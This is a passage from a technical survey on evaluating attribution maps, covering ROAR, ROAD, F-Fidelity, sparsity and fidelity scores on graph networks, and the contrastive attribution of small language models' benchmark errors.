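4. Measure their accuracy on the changed test images. A larger loss of accuracy means a better score for the map.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

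On three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every deletion percentage. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat it. Both make maps for several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Squaring the scores of a single map also helped slightly, enough to beat the random ranking. Squaring moves strongly negative scores to the top of the ranking, so this gain may mean that evidence against a class, which truncated contrastive maps discard, also carries information about the label.

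Sixt and colleagues point out that ROAR does not distinguish converging methods from non-converging ones. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients scored equally badly, although only guided backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers. A ROAR score therefore can't replace a test that changes the weights or the class.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by their heads, and a sparse map correctly highlights the head. After ROAR removes the heads from the training images, a new network can learn to use the bodies, so accuracy may hardly fall and the map gets a poor score even though it is faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of network and the problem of redundant features. They recommend removing several different percentages of the input, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last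 redundant feature is gone.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) shows how late this drop can come. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone for Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The paper's own method did much better, and Grad-CAM did slightly better still. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM's smooth maps may be the reason. Smoothing the maps of the paper's method raised its score to about Grad-CAM's level.

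### Better infilling: ROAD

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. For example, a network might be trained to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Deleting the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but a retrained network can still infer the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score.

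They measured this leak by training networks on the shapes of the removed areas, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on complete images. The leak could be a particular problem for contrastive maps, because they change with the class, so the shape of the removed area will often reveal the class.

Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the holes harder to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

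pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12.

If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled areas by their smoothness.

Better infilling made the results much more consistent. Removing the most relevant pixels first should rank methods in the same order as removing the least relevant first. For eight methods and a fixed fill colour, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with retraining. With the new infilling, it rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 for most relevant first and 0.94 for least relevant first), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

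ROAD still favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished maps without using the network, so the blurring couldn't add any information about it. But blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, probably because it makes the removed pixels form solid areas. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random 50% of individual pixels were removed, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same total area was removed.

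They also prove with a two-pixel example that a map can improve its score by losing all its information about the network. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. Half of the maps rank the first pixel higher and half rank the second higher, depending on the network and method that produced them. If every map is changed to rank the first pixel higher, the test always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the score is perfect. But the maps are now identical, so they contain no information about the network.

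This bias puts detailed pixel maps at a disadvantage. A c-EB map from a coarse intermediate layer could score higher than a contrastive LRP map only because it is smoother. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's score alongside its total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ.

### Training once on random removals

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid retraining a network for each attribution method by fine-tuning one copy on inputs with randomly removed parts. This copy adapts to gaps whose shape carries no information about the label. During the test, they remove a random selection of the highest-ranked elements, and never a larger share of the input than during fine-tuning.

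To check the test itself, they took maps from an established method and replaced increasing shares of them with noise. The noisier maps should rank lower, so the correct order is known in advance. For a ResNet on the CIFAR-100 dataset, the rank correlations were as follows, where −1 means that the test recovered the correct order and 1 that it reversed it:

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared maps | Grad-CAM maps |
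|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random partial removal without fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

Ordinary deletion and ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost backwards, with the noisiest near the top. F-Fidelity's ranking was much better but still had errors. On a second image dataset, Tiny ImageNet, F-Fidelity recovered the correct order for both methods.

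F-Fidelity may also help determine how large a map should be. Zheng and colleagues prove that if a map ranks the elements correctly and the most influential ones form a group of equal importance, the score rises until the map includes the whole group and eventually falls as the map grows further. A contrastive map much smaller than this group would omit elements that matter as much as those it shows. The proof assumes that the network's accuracy depends only on how many elements of each group remain, which is unlikely to hold exactly for photographs. The test also measures the fine-tuned copy, so it can miss evidence that only the original network uses.

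## Studies that score sparsity and faithfulness together

A deletion score depends on how much of the input a map marks for removal, so sparsity and fidelity affect each other whenever researchers compare maps of different sizes. Two studies of graph networks scored c-EB on both and concluded that it was very sparse but low in fidelity, though much of that result comes from how they scored the maps.

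### Molecules and scene graphs

In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) adapted the gradient, Grad-CAM, EB and c-EB to networks that classify graphs. Each layer mixes a node's features with its neighbours' and applies learned weights. After three layers, the network averages the features of all nodes and assigns the graph to one of two classes.

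Three of the five tasks concern molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The network predicts whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain (the BBBP dataset), whether it blocks the enzyme beta-secretase (BACE) or whether it activates the oestrogen receptor (TOX21). The other two tasks classify photographs, one as country or urban and the other as indoor or outdoor. Each photograph is represented as a scene graph, with objects as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. The datasets range from 1,512 molecules to 16,261 scene graphs.

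For each graph, Pope and colleagues made one map per class and rescaled the scores to sum to 1 over all nodes and both classes. They treated a node as highlighted if its score exceeded 0.01, and defined three measures:

- Fidelity is the drop in accuracy after blanking the highlighted nodes, averaged over the classes.
- Contrastivity is the number of nodes highlighted for exactly one class, divided by the number highlighted for at least one.
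- Sparsity is the share of nodes highlighted for neither class.

The three-input network illustrates contrastivity and sparsity if its inputs count as nodes. EB highlights x₁ and x₂ for class A, and x₁ and x₃ for class B. Contrastivity is 67% because two of the three nodes belong to only one map, and sparsity is zero because every node appears in at least one map. c-EB highlights only x₂ for A and only x₃ for B, so contrastivity is 100% and sparsity is 33%.

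The table lists fidelity, contrastivity (%) and sparsity (%), in that order:

| Method | Country/urban | Indoor/outdoor | BBBP | BACE | TOX21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.40 / 0 / 12 | 0.40 / 0 / 14 | 0.19 / 0 / 0 | 0.38 / 1 / 0 | 0.53 / 0 / 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 / 100 / 3 | 0.25 / 100 / 3 | 0.17 / 100 / 6 | 0.36 / 100 / 9 | 0.11 / 100 / 5 |
| EB | 0.12 / 30 / 61 | 0.06 / 68 / 64 | 0.18 / 51 / 40 | 0.38 / 60 / 51 | 0.19 / 49 / 30 |
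| c-EB | 0.07 / 81 / 59 | 0.04 / 73 / 76 | 0.18 / 97 / 41 | 0.35 / 97 / 53 | 0.12 / 97 / 31 |

Pope and colleagues call the gradient method "contrastive gradient", although it only discards negative gradients and does not subtract another class. They conclude that it has the highest fidelity but is unsuitable for explaining a particular class. They recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size. For large graphs, where nobody can inspect every node, they suggest c-EB, although its fidelity is lower.

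The results support this ranking less clearly than the conclusion suggests. c-EB averaged 52% sparsity over the five tasks and EB averaged 49%, but the standard deviation between graphs was 14 to 25 percentage points. c-EB's fidelity was low on the scene graphs, but on BBBP and BACE it was within 0.03 of the gradient method's.

### How many nodes each method removed

The sparsity measure combines the maps for both classes. If the fidelity test blanks one class's map at a time, as the averaging over classes implies, the relevant size is that of a single map. One can estimate it from the published averages as

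average share of nodes in one map = (1 − sparsity) × (1 − contrastivity / 2).

For EB in the three-input network this gives 1 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.67, or two of the three inputs, as it should. For the real datasets the result is approximate, because it multiplies averages taken over many graphs:

| Method | Country/urban | Indoor/outdoor | BBBP | BACE | TOX21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 88% | 86% | >99% | 99% | >99% |
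| Grad-CAM | 49% | 49% | 47% | 45% | 48% |
| EB | 33% | 23% | 44% | 34% | 53% |
| c-EB | 24% | 15% | 31% | 24% | 35% |

On the molecules, the gradient method highlighted almost every atom, so its fidelity is the accuracy lost when the whole molecule is removed. Any other method that highlighted everything would get the same score. The gradient method's high fidelity therefore doesn't show whether it can tell important atoms from unimportant ones.

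Grad-CAM highlighted 47% of a BBBP molecule for each class and EB highlighted 44%, yet their published sparsity scores are 6% and 40%. Grad-CAM scores much lower because its maps for the two classes don't overlap, so together they cover almost the whole molecule. This sparsity measure therefore penalises a method for being contrastive.

c-EB had almost the same fidelity as Grad-CAM on all three molecule datasets while removing about half to three quarters as many atoms. On the scene graphs, it removed at most half as many objects as Grad-CAM, and its fidelity was 0.07 and 0.04, against 0.25 for Grad-CAM. It is unclear from the published scores whether c-EB chose worse objects or just too few.

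The near-perfect contrastivity of Grad-CAM and c-EB comes from having only two classes. In a two-class softmax network, raising one logit has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the other. Each training step therefore changes the output weights of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, and the weights end up close to opposites. Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes are then nearly opposite before truncation and have almost no nodes in common after it. c-EB's maps also barely overlap, because the negated copy of one class's output weights closely resembles the other class's weights. Neither argument holds with 1,000 classes, so these scores don't predict how well the methods would separate two breeds of dog.

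The cut-off of 0.01 makes sparsity and fidelity depend on the size of the graph. Because the scores sum to 1 over both classes, a completely even map gives each of n nodes a score of 1/(2n). For a molecule with 24 atoms, about the average in BBBP, that is 0.021, so every atom counts as highlighted. In a molecule with more than 50 atoms (the largest in BBBP have about 100), every score in an even map falls below the cut-off, so the map has 100% sparsity and zero fidelity even though it is as diffuse as possible.

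In their longer paper on molecules, Pope and colleagues mention another drawback of sparsity. c-EB could not capture a whole benzene group, a ring of six carbon atoms, and Grad-CAM did better. They infer that the best level of sparsity may depend on the application. However, the two methods score atoms at different depths. Grad-CAM uses the last layer, where an atom's features already include information from atoms up to three bonds away, enough to span the ring. c-EB passes its scores down to the input. An incomplete ring is less useful to a chemist looking for functional groups, but it doesn't show that the network used the missing atoms.

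### Rumours on social media

Chin and Lee used the same kinds of measures to compare contrastive token LRP, which keeps only the tokens that support the predicted class more than the other classes, with ordinary LRP, Grad-CAM and c-EB. They tested three networks that classify discussion threads. BiGCN passes information down and up the tree of replies, EBGCN does the same but also learns a weight for each reply link, and ClaHi-GAT uses attention on an undirected graph. They trained each network on threads from Twitter, the Chinese platform Weibo and PHEME, a multilingual collection of rumours. Accuracy was about 93% on Weibo and 68–76% on Twitter, but only 42% on PHEME.

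Chin and Lee define fidelity as the share of threads whose predicted label changes after the removal, which can differ greatly from the drop in accuracy that Pope and colleagues measure. If removal makes 10 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong predictions correct in a set of 100 threads, accuracy stays the same, so Pope and colleagues' measure is zero, while Chin and Lee's is 0.2. Counting changed labels suits PHEME, where the networks are often wrong even before the removal.

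The results for Twitter were as follows, with fidelity before sparsity. Chin and Lee averaged the fidelity over several fixed amounts of removal.

| Method | Unit removed | BiGCN | EBGCN | ClaHi-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-EB | Post | 0.038 / 0.651 | 0.004 / 0.568 | 0.000 / 1.000 |
| Grad-CAM | Post | 0.116 / 0.205 | 0.041 / 0.438 | 0.120 / 0.270 |
| LRP | Post | 0.081 / 0.576 | 0.026 / 0.504 | 0.038 / 0.489 |
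| LRP | Token | 0.526 / 0.546 | 0.380 / 0.502 | 0.546 / 0.492 |
| Contrastive token LRP | Token | 0.488 / 0.587 | 0.674 / 0.781 | 0.555 / 0.743 |

c-EB had the lowest fidelity in all nine combinations of network and dataset, and never exceeded 0.002 on Weibo or PHEME. Chin and Lee conclude that this severely limits its use for understanding a model.

With ClaHi-GAT, c-EB scored exactly 1.000 for sparsity and 0.000 for fidelity on all three datasets, which looks like a failed measurement. A sparsity of 1 means that no post in any thread passed the cut-off of 0.01, so the test had nothing to remove and no prediction could change.

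Chin and Lee do not state how they scaled the scores before applying the cut-off, and c-EB is very sensitive to this choice. EB's winning probabilities sum to 1, so the average score in a thread of 200 posts is 0.005, and subtraction makes the scores even smaller. In the three-input network, c-EB gives x₂ a score of 0.25, and each of the mixing layers added earlier divides it by four. After three layers the score is 0.004, so a fixed cut-off of 0.01 would discard x₂ even though it is still the correct answer. Text embeddings also contain negative values, which EB's formula cannot turn into valid probabilities.

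The unit of removal had an even larger effect. Removing single tokens instead of whole posts raised the fidelity of ordinary LRP from 0.081 to 0.526 with BiGCN on Twitter, and from 0.038 to 0.546 with ClaHi-GAT. Chin and Lee suggest that removing a whole post affects the classes more evenly, so the prediction is less likely to change. Most of the gap between c-EB and contrastive token LRP may therefore come from removing posts for one and tokens for the other.

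The two token-level methods allow a fairer test of contrast. The contrastive filter raised fidelity in seven of the nine combinations, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. Chin and Lee report an average gain of 26%, but two combinations account for most of it, and the median gain is about 7%. Some gain was to be expected because the filter resembles a deletion test. Even so, the results show that a contrastive step need not reduce fidelity. Contrastive token LRP was also sparser than ordinary token LRP every time.

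### Multiplying fidelity by sparsity

Chin and Lee multiply average fidelity by average sparsity, but the product doesn't show which of the two is lower. A map with a fidelity of 0.9 and a sparsity of 0.5 scores 0.45, as does a map with those values swapped. A fraud investigator who must find everything the model relied on would prefer the first map, while someone with time to check only a few items might prefer the second.

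This happened in their own results for BiGCN on Twitter. The product was 0.287 for both contrastive and ordinary token LRP, although the contrastive version had lower fidelity and higher sparsity. The product was slightly higher for c-EB (0.025) than for Grad-CAM (0.024), even though removing c-EB's posts changed the prediction only a third as often as removing Grad-CAM's.

A useless map can also score above zero on the product. If every element contributes independently to the output and a map highlights a random share s of them, the expected fidelity is s and the sparsity is 1 − s, so the product is s(1 − s). This reaches 0.25 at s = 0.5, so a random map can get a respectable score by highlighting half the input. Real networks are rarely so simple, but the calculation shows why a combined score needs to be compared with that of a random map of the same size, which Chin and Lee did not include.

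Their two factors also describe different maps. The fidelity is an average over fixed amounts of removal, whereas the sparsity is that of the map the method produced. A very small map can therefore receive credit for its size together with fidelity measured at other sizes. (One of the published products is a misprint: token LRP with EBGCN on Weibo should score 0.229, the product of 0.461 and 0.497, and not 0.083. The average improvement of 67% that Chin and Lee report matches the corrected value.)

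Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, describe another combined score. Its two parts, Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency: the drops in the predicted probability after removing the highlighted elements and after keeping only those. A good map should have a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. The characterisation score is their harmonic mean,

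2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−).

The characterisation score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either of its parts is low. But a map that highlights the whole graph scores extremely well, because removing everything usually destroys the prediction and keeping everything preserves it. The score therefore needs a separate limit on map size.

The survey's formula for contrastivity correlates the scores for different classes, so lower values are better, whereas higher values are better on Pope and colleagues' original measure. Readers need to check the formula before comparing contrastivity between papers.

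### Comparing maps of equal size

Removing fewer elements usually changes the output less, whichever method chose them. If the elements contribute independently and none counts against the class, removing three elements lowers the class score at least as much as removing only two of them. A sparse map therefore tends to score lower when fidelity is measured by this drop. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, give this reason for comparing fidelity only at similar levels of sparsity.

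This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a graph has ten nodes, numbered 1 to 10, that contribute 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, respectively, to a logit of 100. Method P ranks the nodes 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and highlights the first two. Method Q ranks them 3, 5, 1, 4, 7, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 and highlights the first eight.

| Nodes removed | Drop with P | Drop with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each method's own map | 50 | 97 |
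| 2 | 50 | 23 |
| 5 | 82 | 67 |
| 8 | 97 | 97 |

When each method is scored on its own map, Q has almost twice the fidelity of P. When both remove two nodes, P has more than twice the fidelity of Q because it ranks the most important nodes first. The difference disappears after eight nodes because both methods have removed the same ones. A comparison should therefore cover several numbers of removed nodes, including small ones.

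Yuan and colleagues used such comparisons to test SubgraphX, a method that looks for a single connected group of important nodes. It starts with the whole graph, prunes nodes in many orders and scores each remaining group by its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when the group joins various combinations of other nodes. SubgraphX had the highest fidelity in five of six experiments on molecules, sentences and artificial graphs, and was slightly behind another method in the sixth. Its design gave it some advantage, because both its search and the test replace missing nodes' features with zeros and measure the predicted probability.

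Truncated contrastive maps are harder to compare at equal sizes because many of their scores are tied at zero. Ranking the nodes by their signed scores avoids the ties, but the experiment then tests the full ranking, including the part that the map doesn't display.

Chin and Lee also removed posts and tokens at fixed levels, but their description leaves some doubt about the levels. They describe removing 80% of the elements at a sparsity of 0.8, but by their own definition a map with that sparsity should contain only 20% of them. If removal stopped once a map ran out of highlighted elements, c-EB also removed fewer posts than the other methods, so the methods did not remove equal numbers of posts.

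### Maps that are sufficient but not necessary

Even for maps of equal size, removing a map's elements and keeping only those elements can lead to opposite conclusions about its faithfulness. Suppose a review calls a film brilliant, moving and funny, and any one of these words is enough for a network to predict that the review is positive. A map that highlights only "brilliant" is then sufficient for the prediction, but deleting that word barely changes the prediction because the other two remain.

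*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compares attribution methods at controlled levels of sparsity on nine datasets. FlowX scores message flows, the routes that information takes from node to node through the layers of a graph network. One version is trained to highlight the parts whose removal changes the prediction most, and another to highlight parts that preserve the prediction when only they remain. Each version outperformed most other methods on the test that matched its training.

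The main exception was a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment. RC-Explainer, which builds up an explanation from nothing, was better than FlowX at preserving the prediction with few words, but it was weak at finding all the words that had to be removed to change it. Gui and colleagues think that one or two keywords can be enough for a prediction, while changing it requires removing many words. A sparse map can therefore have low deletion fidelity because the evidence is redundant, even if every element it shows was important to the network. Studies that report low deletion fidelity for a contrastive map should also report the network's prediction when only the highlighted elements remain.

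*FlowX* also includes a test that measures sparsity against a known correct answer. In its artificial traffic networks, the label depends on whether more car flows or bicycle flows cross a congested junction. The test goes down each method's ranking until it has covered all the true flows, then calculates the share of elements left. A high value means the method can produce a small map without missing anything relevant. Methods that score flows did better than methods that score edges, but the units were again different. A graph has many more possible flows than edges, so the true flows make up a smaller share of the total from the start.

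### Evidence from images

On images, Suwal and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index and faithfulness with the deletion test ROAD. ROAD uses only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so being more concentrated does not by itself change a map's faithfulness score.

One study removed up to 70% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, and accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. For plain gradient maps, sparsity peaked with about 10% of the weights removed and faithfulness with 20%, and both peaks were higher than the original network's scores. With Integrated Gradients, faithfulness peaked at much heavier pruning than sparsity did, and the maps looked noisier at that level of pruning.

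This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness, but it comes from one architecture and one dataset. Pruning also changed which image patterns influenced the network most. For the class "parachute", these were clean views of colourful canopies in the original network, but from 30% pruning onwards they became increasingly mixed with unrelated textures. A noisier attribution map of a heavily pruned network may therefore accurately reflect added noise in the network's computation.

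Image studies have the same problem with units as the rumour study. Grad-CAM and its relatives score coarse regions, so a test that removes individual pixels depends partly on how the software enlarges the map. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) therefore delete whole regions when they evaluate such maps, and they report sparseness separately. Their method, *NObSP*, splits a prediction into one contribution function per feature. They warn that no single measure is neutral between families of attribution methods.

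### Does greater sparsity reduce faithfulness?

Shortening a given ranking usually lowers its deletion fidelity because fewer elements are removed, which would happen even with a perfect method. There is only weak evidence for the more important claim that methods which produce sparse maps choose worse elements.

Pope and colleagues' scene graphs are the best case for considering fidelity and sparsity together. Dividing fidelity by the estimated share of nodes removed gives a rough idea of how much each node mattered. For every 10% of the objects removed, accuracy fell by about 0.05 with Grad-CAM in both tasks. With EB it fell by 0.036 in the country/urban task and 0.026 in the indoor/outdoor task, and with c-EB by 0.029 and 0.027. Accuracy may not fall linearly, so small differences between these numbers mean little. Still, EB and c-EB both seem to have chosen less influential objects than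 Grad-CAM, and subtracting the negated class seems to have made the maps smaller without making the choice much worse. If so, the low fidelity is more likely due to the positive-only rule and to passing the scores all the way down to the input than to the contrast.

On molecules, c-EB needed fewer atoms than Grad-CAM for the same effect, and in the rumour study the contrastive filter usually improved both sparsity and faithfulness. A direct test would rank nodes by c-EB's signed scores, remove the same number of nodes for every method, and include a random ranking for comparison. If c-EB still did worse than EB when few nodes were removed, that would be evidence that contrast reduces faithfulness.

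## Contrastive attribution of language model errors

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step, its last layer computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. Each step is therefore a classification, and contrastive attribution works much as it does for images. Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to a particular error, so the analyst usually compares the token the model produced with a single alternative.

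### Explaining one token rather than another

If a model wrote token t where token c would have been right, the quantity to explain is the difference between their logits:

Δℓ = ℓ(t) − ℓ(c) = h · (uₜ − u_c).

Here h is the vector of activations from which the model predicts the next token, and uₜ and u_c are the output weights for the two tokens. A logit difference of 1 makes t about 2.7 times as probable as c. In the resulting map, prompt tokens with positive scores favoured t and those with negative scores favoured c.

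*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this kind of explanation for language models. In its example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution map gives the highest score to "from", which is followed by a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit that pattern just as well. A contrastive map highlights "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

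Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used the same contrast to study errors on standard benchmarks. They used AttnLRP to pass relevance from Δℓ back to the prompt. As in c-EB, this takes only one backward pass, but they kept the negative scores and showed them in a second colour.

### How AttnLRP handles attention

In an attention layer, a softmax gives each token a weight, and the layer adds up the tokens' value vectors in proportion to these weights. Standard LRP rules do not suit these products, the softmax or layer normalisation, so *AttnLRP* (2024) adds rules for them. Its rule for products is the equal split between factors mentioned earlier. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 5 and −5, so the output is 4 − 1 = 3. If the output's relevance is also 3, the first token's weight and value receive 2 each, and the second token's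 receive −0.5 each. The weights' relevance then passes through the softmax according to

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ R′ⱼ),

where xᵢ is a token's score before the softmax, sᵢ is its attention weight and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. The subtraction accounts for competition between tokens, since raising one token's weight lowers the others. Layer normalisation passes relevance on unchanged.

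The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. In the example, 1.5 units enter the softmax and only about 1.1 come out. *Revisiting LRP* finds that LRP methods for transformers also lose relevance because they ignore the positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text. The scores in a contrastive AttnLRP map therefore only roughly add up to Δℓ.

No published study appears to have run EB or c-EB itself on a transformer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) cites EB as earlier work but develops its own method of propagating relevance. The closest relative is the two-player game that *Playing the Network Backward* tested on a vision transformer. A transformer's hidden activations can be negative, with no lower bound, so even the shift that Zhang and colleagues proposed for tanh would not make EB's formula usable. The evidence on language models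 therefore concerns the contrast, not winner-take-all propagation.

### Choosing the errors and the tokens

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures of small open models on four benchmarks. The models are from the Qwen3 family, and their names give the number of parameters in billions.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable for attribution | Average prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
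| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

For each failure, they looked for the earliest token at which the answer went wrong. Four larger language models each proposed one, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two proposals fell within three tokens of each other in 87–89% of cases, but matched exactly in only 56–74%. The exact position matters because moving it by one token changes which choice the map explains.

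The analysts then chose as the contrast token the highest-ranked suitable token among the model's ten most likely ones. If none was suitable, they looked at the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, such as Qwen3-1.7B for Qwen3-0.6B. If that also failed, they chose a token by hand. Replacing the wrong token with the contrast token had to redirect the model toward a correct answer, and Δℓ had to exceed 1, partly because differences in numerical precision alone can change logits by about 0.5.

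These conditions give clean comparisons, but they excluded about two thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because no contrast token met them. The findings therefore apply to errors that a single different token would have fixed. A long argument that goes wrong gradually has no such token, and Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps in future work.

### How often the maps explained an error

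Two annotators sorted the cases by whether the cause was visible in the map of the prompt, only in an attribution graph, or in neither. An attribution graph shows how much relevance passes between the hidden states of different tokens from layer to layer. The map alone was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, many errors remained unexplained even with the graph. A separate analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus found that the map gave no clue in 23, so it was informative in 34, or 60%. (The paper describes these 57 as all the usable cases from the three benchmarks, but the percentages in the table imply about 145.)

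The most common diagnosis on all four benchmarks was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. In one IFEval case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", where the contrast token was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it received no negative score in Qwen3-0.6B, while in Qwen3-4B its score was clearly negative.

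Other errors came from giving too much weight to an irrelevant token. In a coding task, the function had to list the even digits between a and b, regardless of which was larger. The model started its loop at a instead of the smaller number, and the map gave a high score to an uninformative "(a" earlier in the prompt.

In another case, the model wrote "First" when it should have written an opening double angle bracket. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher. The map of the prompt showed strong evidence on both sides and did not explain why "First" scored higher. According to the attribution graph, the bracket's relevance overtook that of "First" at layer 16, but "First" then contributed more to the final position in the later layers. The graph shows how relevance was assigned along each path, but nobody blocked those paths to see whether the output changed.

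In one of the unexplained MATH errors, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Every digit in the prompt matters here, so knowing which tokens mattered does little to show where the calculation failed. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons, whereas their graphs combine all the neurons at each position.

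In another MATH error, the graph attributed the wrong choice mostly to internal biases, above all the marker at the start of the text, and hardly at all to the reasoning in the prompt. Special markers like this often get very large scores, so Tan and colleagues leave them out when they scale the colours of the prompt maps. This makes the ordinary words readable but, as this case shows, it can also hide the largest contribution.

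### What these case studies can show

A case study can suggest a cause to test, but it cannot establish how often that cause occurs or whether the map identified it correctly. The diagnoses also depended heavily on the annotators. Before the two annotators discussed their categories, they agreed on whether the map or graph explained the error in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. They agreed on the type of error in only 39–58% of cases. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% on the first question and 83% on the second, but Tan and colleagues report no new figures for the other benchmarks.

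They did run one test that doesn't depend on human judgement. For 60 failures, they masked the highest-ranked prompt tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. They also measured how concentrated the maps were:

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Errors removed | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 0.73 |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 0.68 |

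The sparser maps also did better in the masking test, which is further evidence against a fixed trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness. But the comparison does not include a random ranking, and a model that stops making one error may make another. More importantly, the test cannot confirm the most common diagnosis, that a token had too little weight, because it masks tokens that pushed the model towards the error rather than tokens that failed to push it away. Repeating or rewording the instruction against commas would test that diagnosis more directly.

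The comma example may have a different explanation. Tan and colleagues compared methods on the same prompt and report that AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If those scores were positive, mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one, so the model did not overlook the instruction.

Larger models and later training checkpoints shifted the scores towards the correct token, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence of genuine improvement. Some of this shift is unavoidable because the scores add up roughly to Δℓ, so they must become more negative overall once a larger model prefers the correct token. Only their distribution over the prompt is independent evidence. The most informative change is therefore in the scores of the instructions, which favoured the correct token in the larger models but not in the 0.6B model.

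*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* proposes a stricter standard for explanations, that they should help someone predict how edits to the prompt will change the model's behaviour. AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted these changes no better than agents that only read the transcript. Those tools differ from attribution maps, so the result isn't direct evidence against contrastive attribution, but the same experiment would be a good test of it.

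### How the contrast token shapes the finding

As with images, the choice of contrast changes what the attribution measures, and here the analyst chooses the contrast case by case. Suppose the word "commas" in the instruction lowers the logits of both the comma and the semicolon by 2 and leaves "and" unchanged. With "and" as the contrast token, "commas" scores −2, so the model seems to have used the instruction. If the contrast is the semicolon instead, "commas" scores 0 and the model seems to have ignored the instruction. Both maps are correct, but an analyst who saw only the second would wrongly conclude that the instruction had no effect on the comma.

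Tan and colleagues checked this dependence by trying three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten prompt tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. This is reassuring about the positive scores, which show evidence for the wrong token, since that token is the same in every comparison. The negative scores, which show evidence for the contrast token, are likely to vary more, and the most common diagnosis depends on them.

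Contrastive maps may also be less helpful for errors than for correct answers. Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the right form. For example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". When GPT-2 preferred the right form, contrastive maps found the known word better than ordinary maps did, with every method and measure. When it preferred the wrong form, neither kind of map was clearly better. The maps may still be accurate in these cases, because a model that preferred "herself" may not have used "teenagers" at all.

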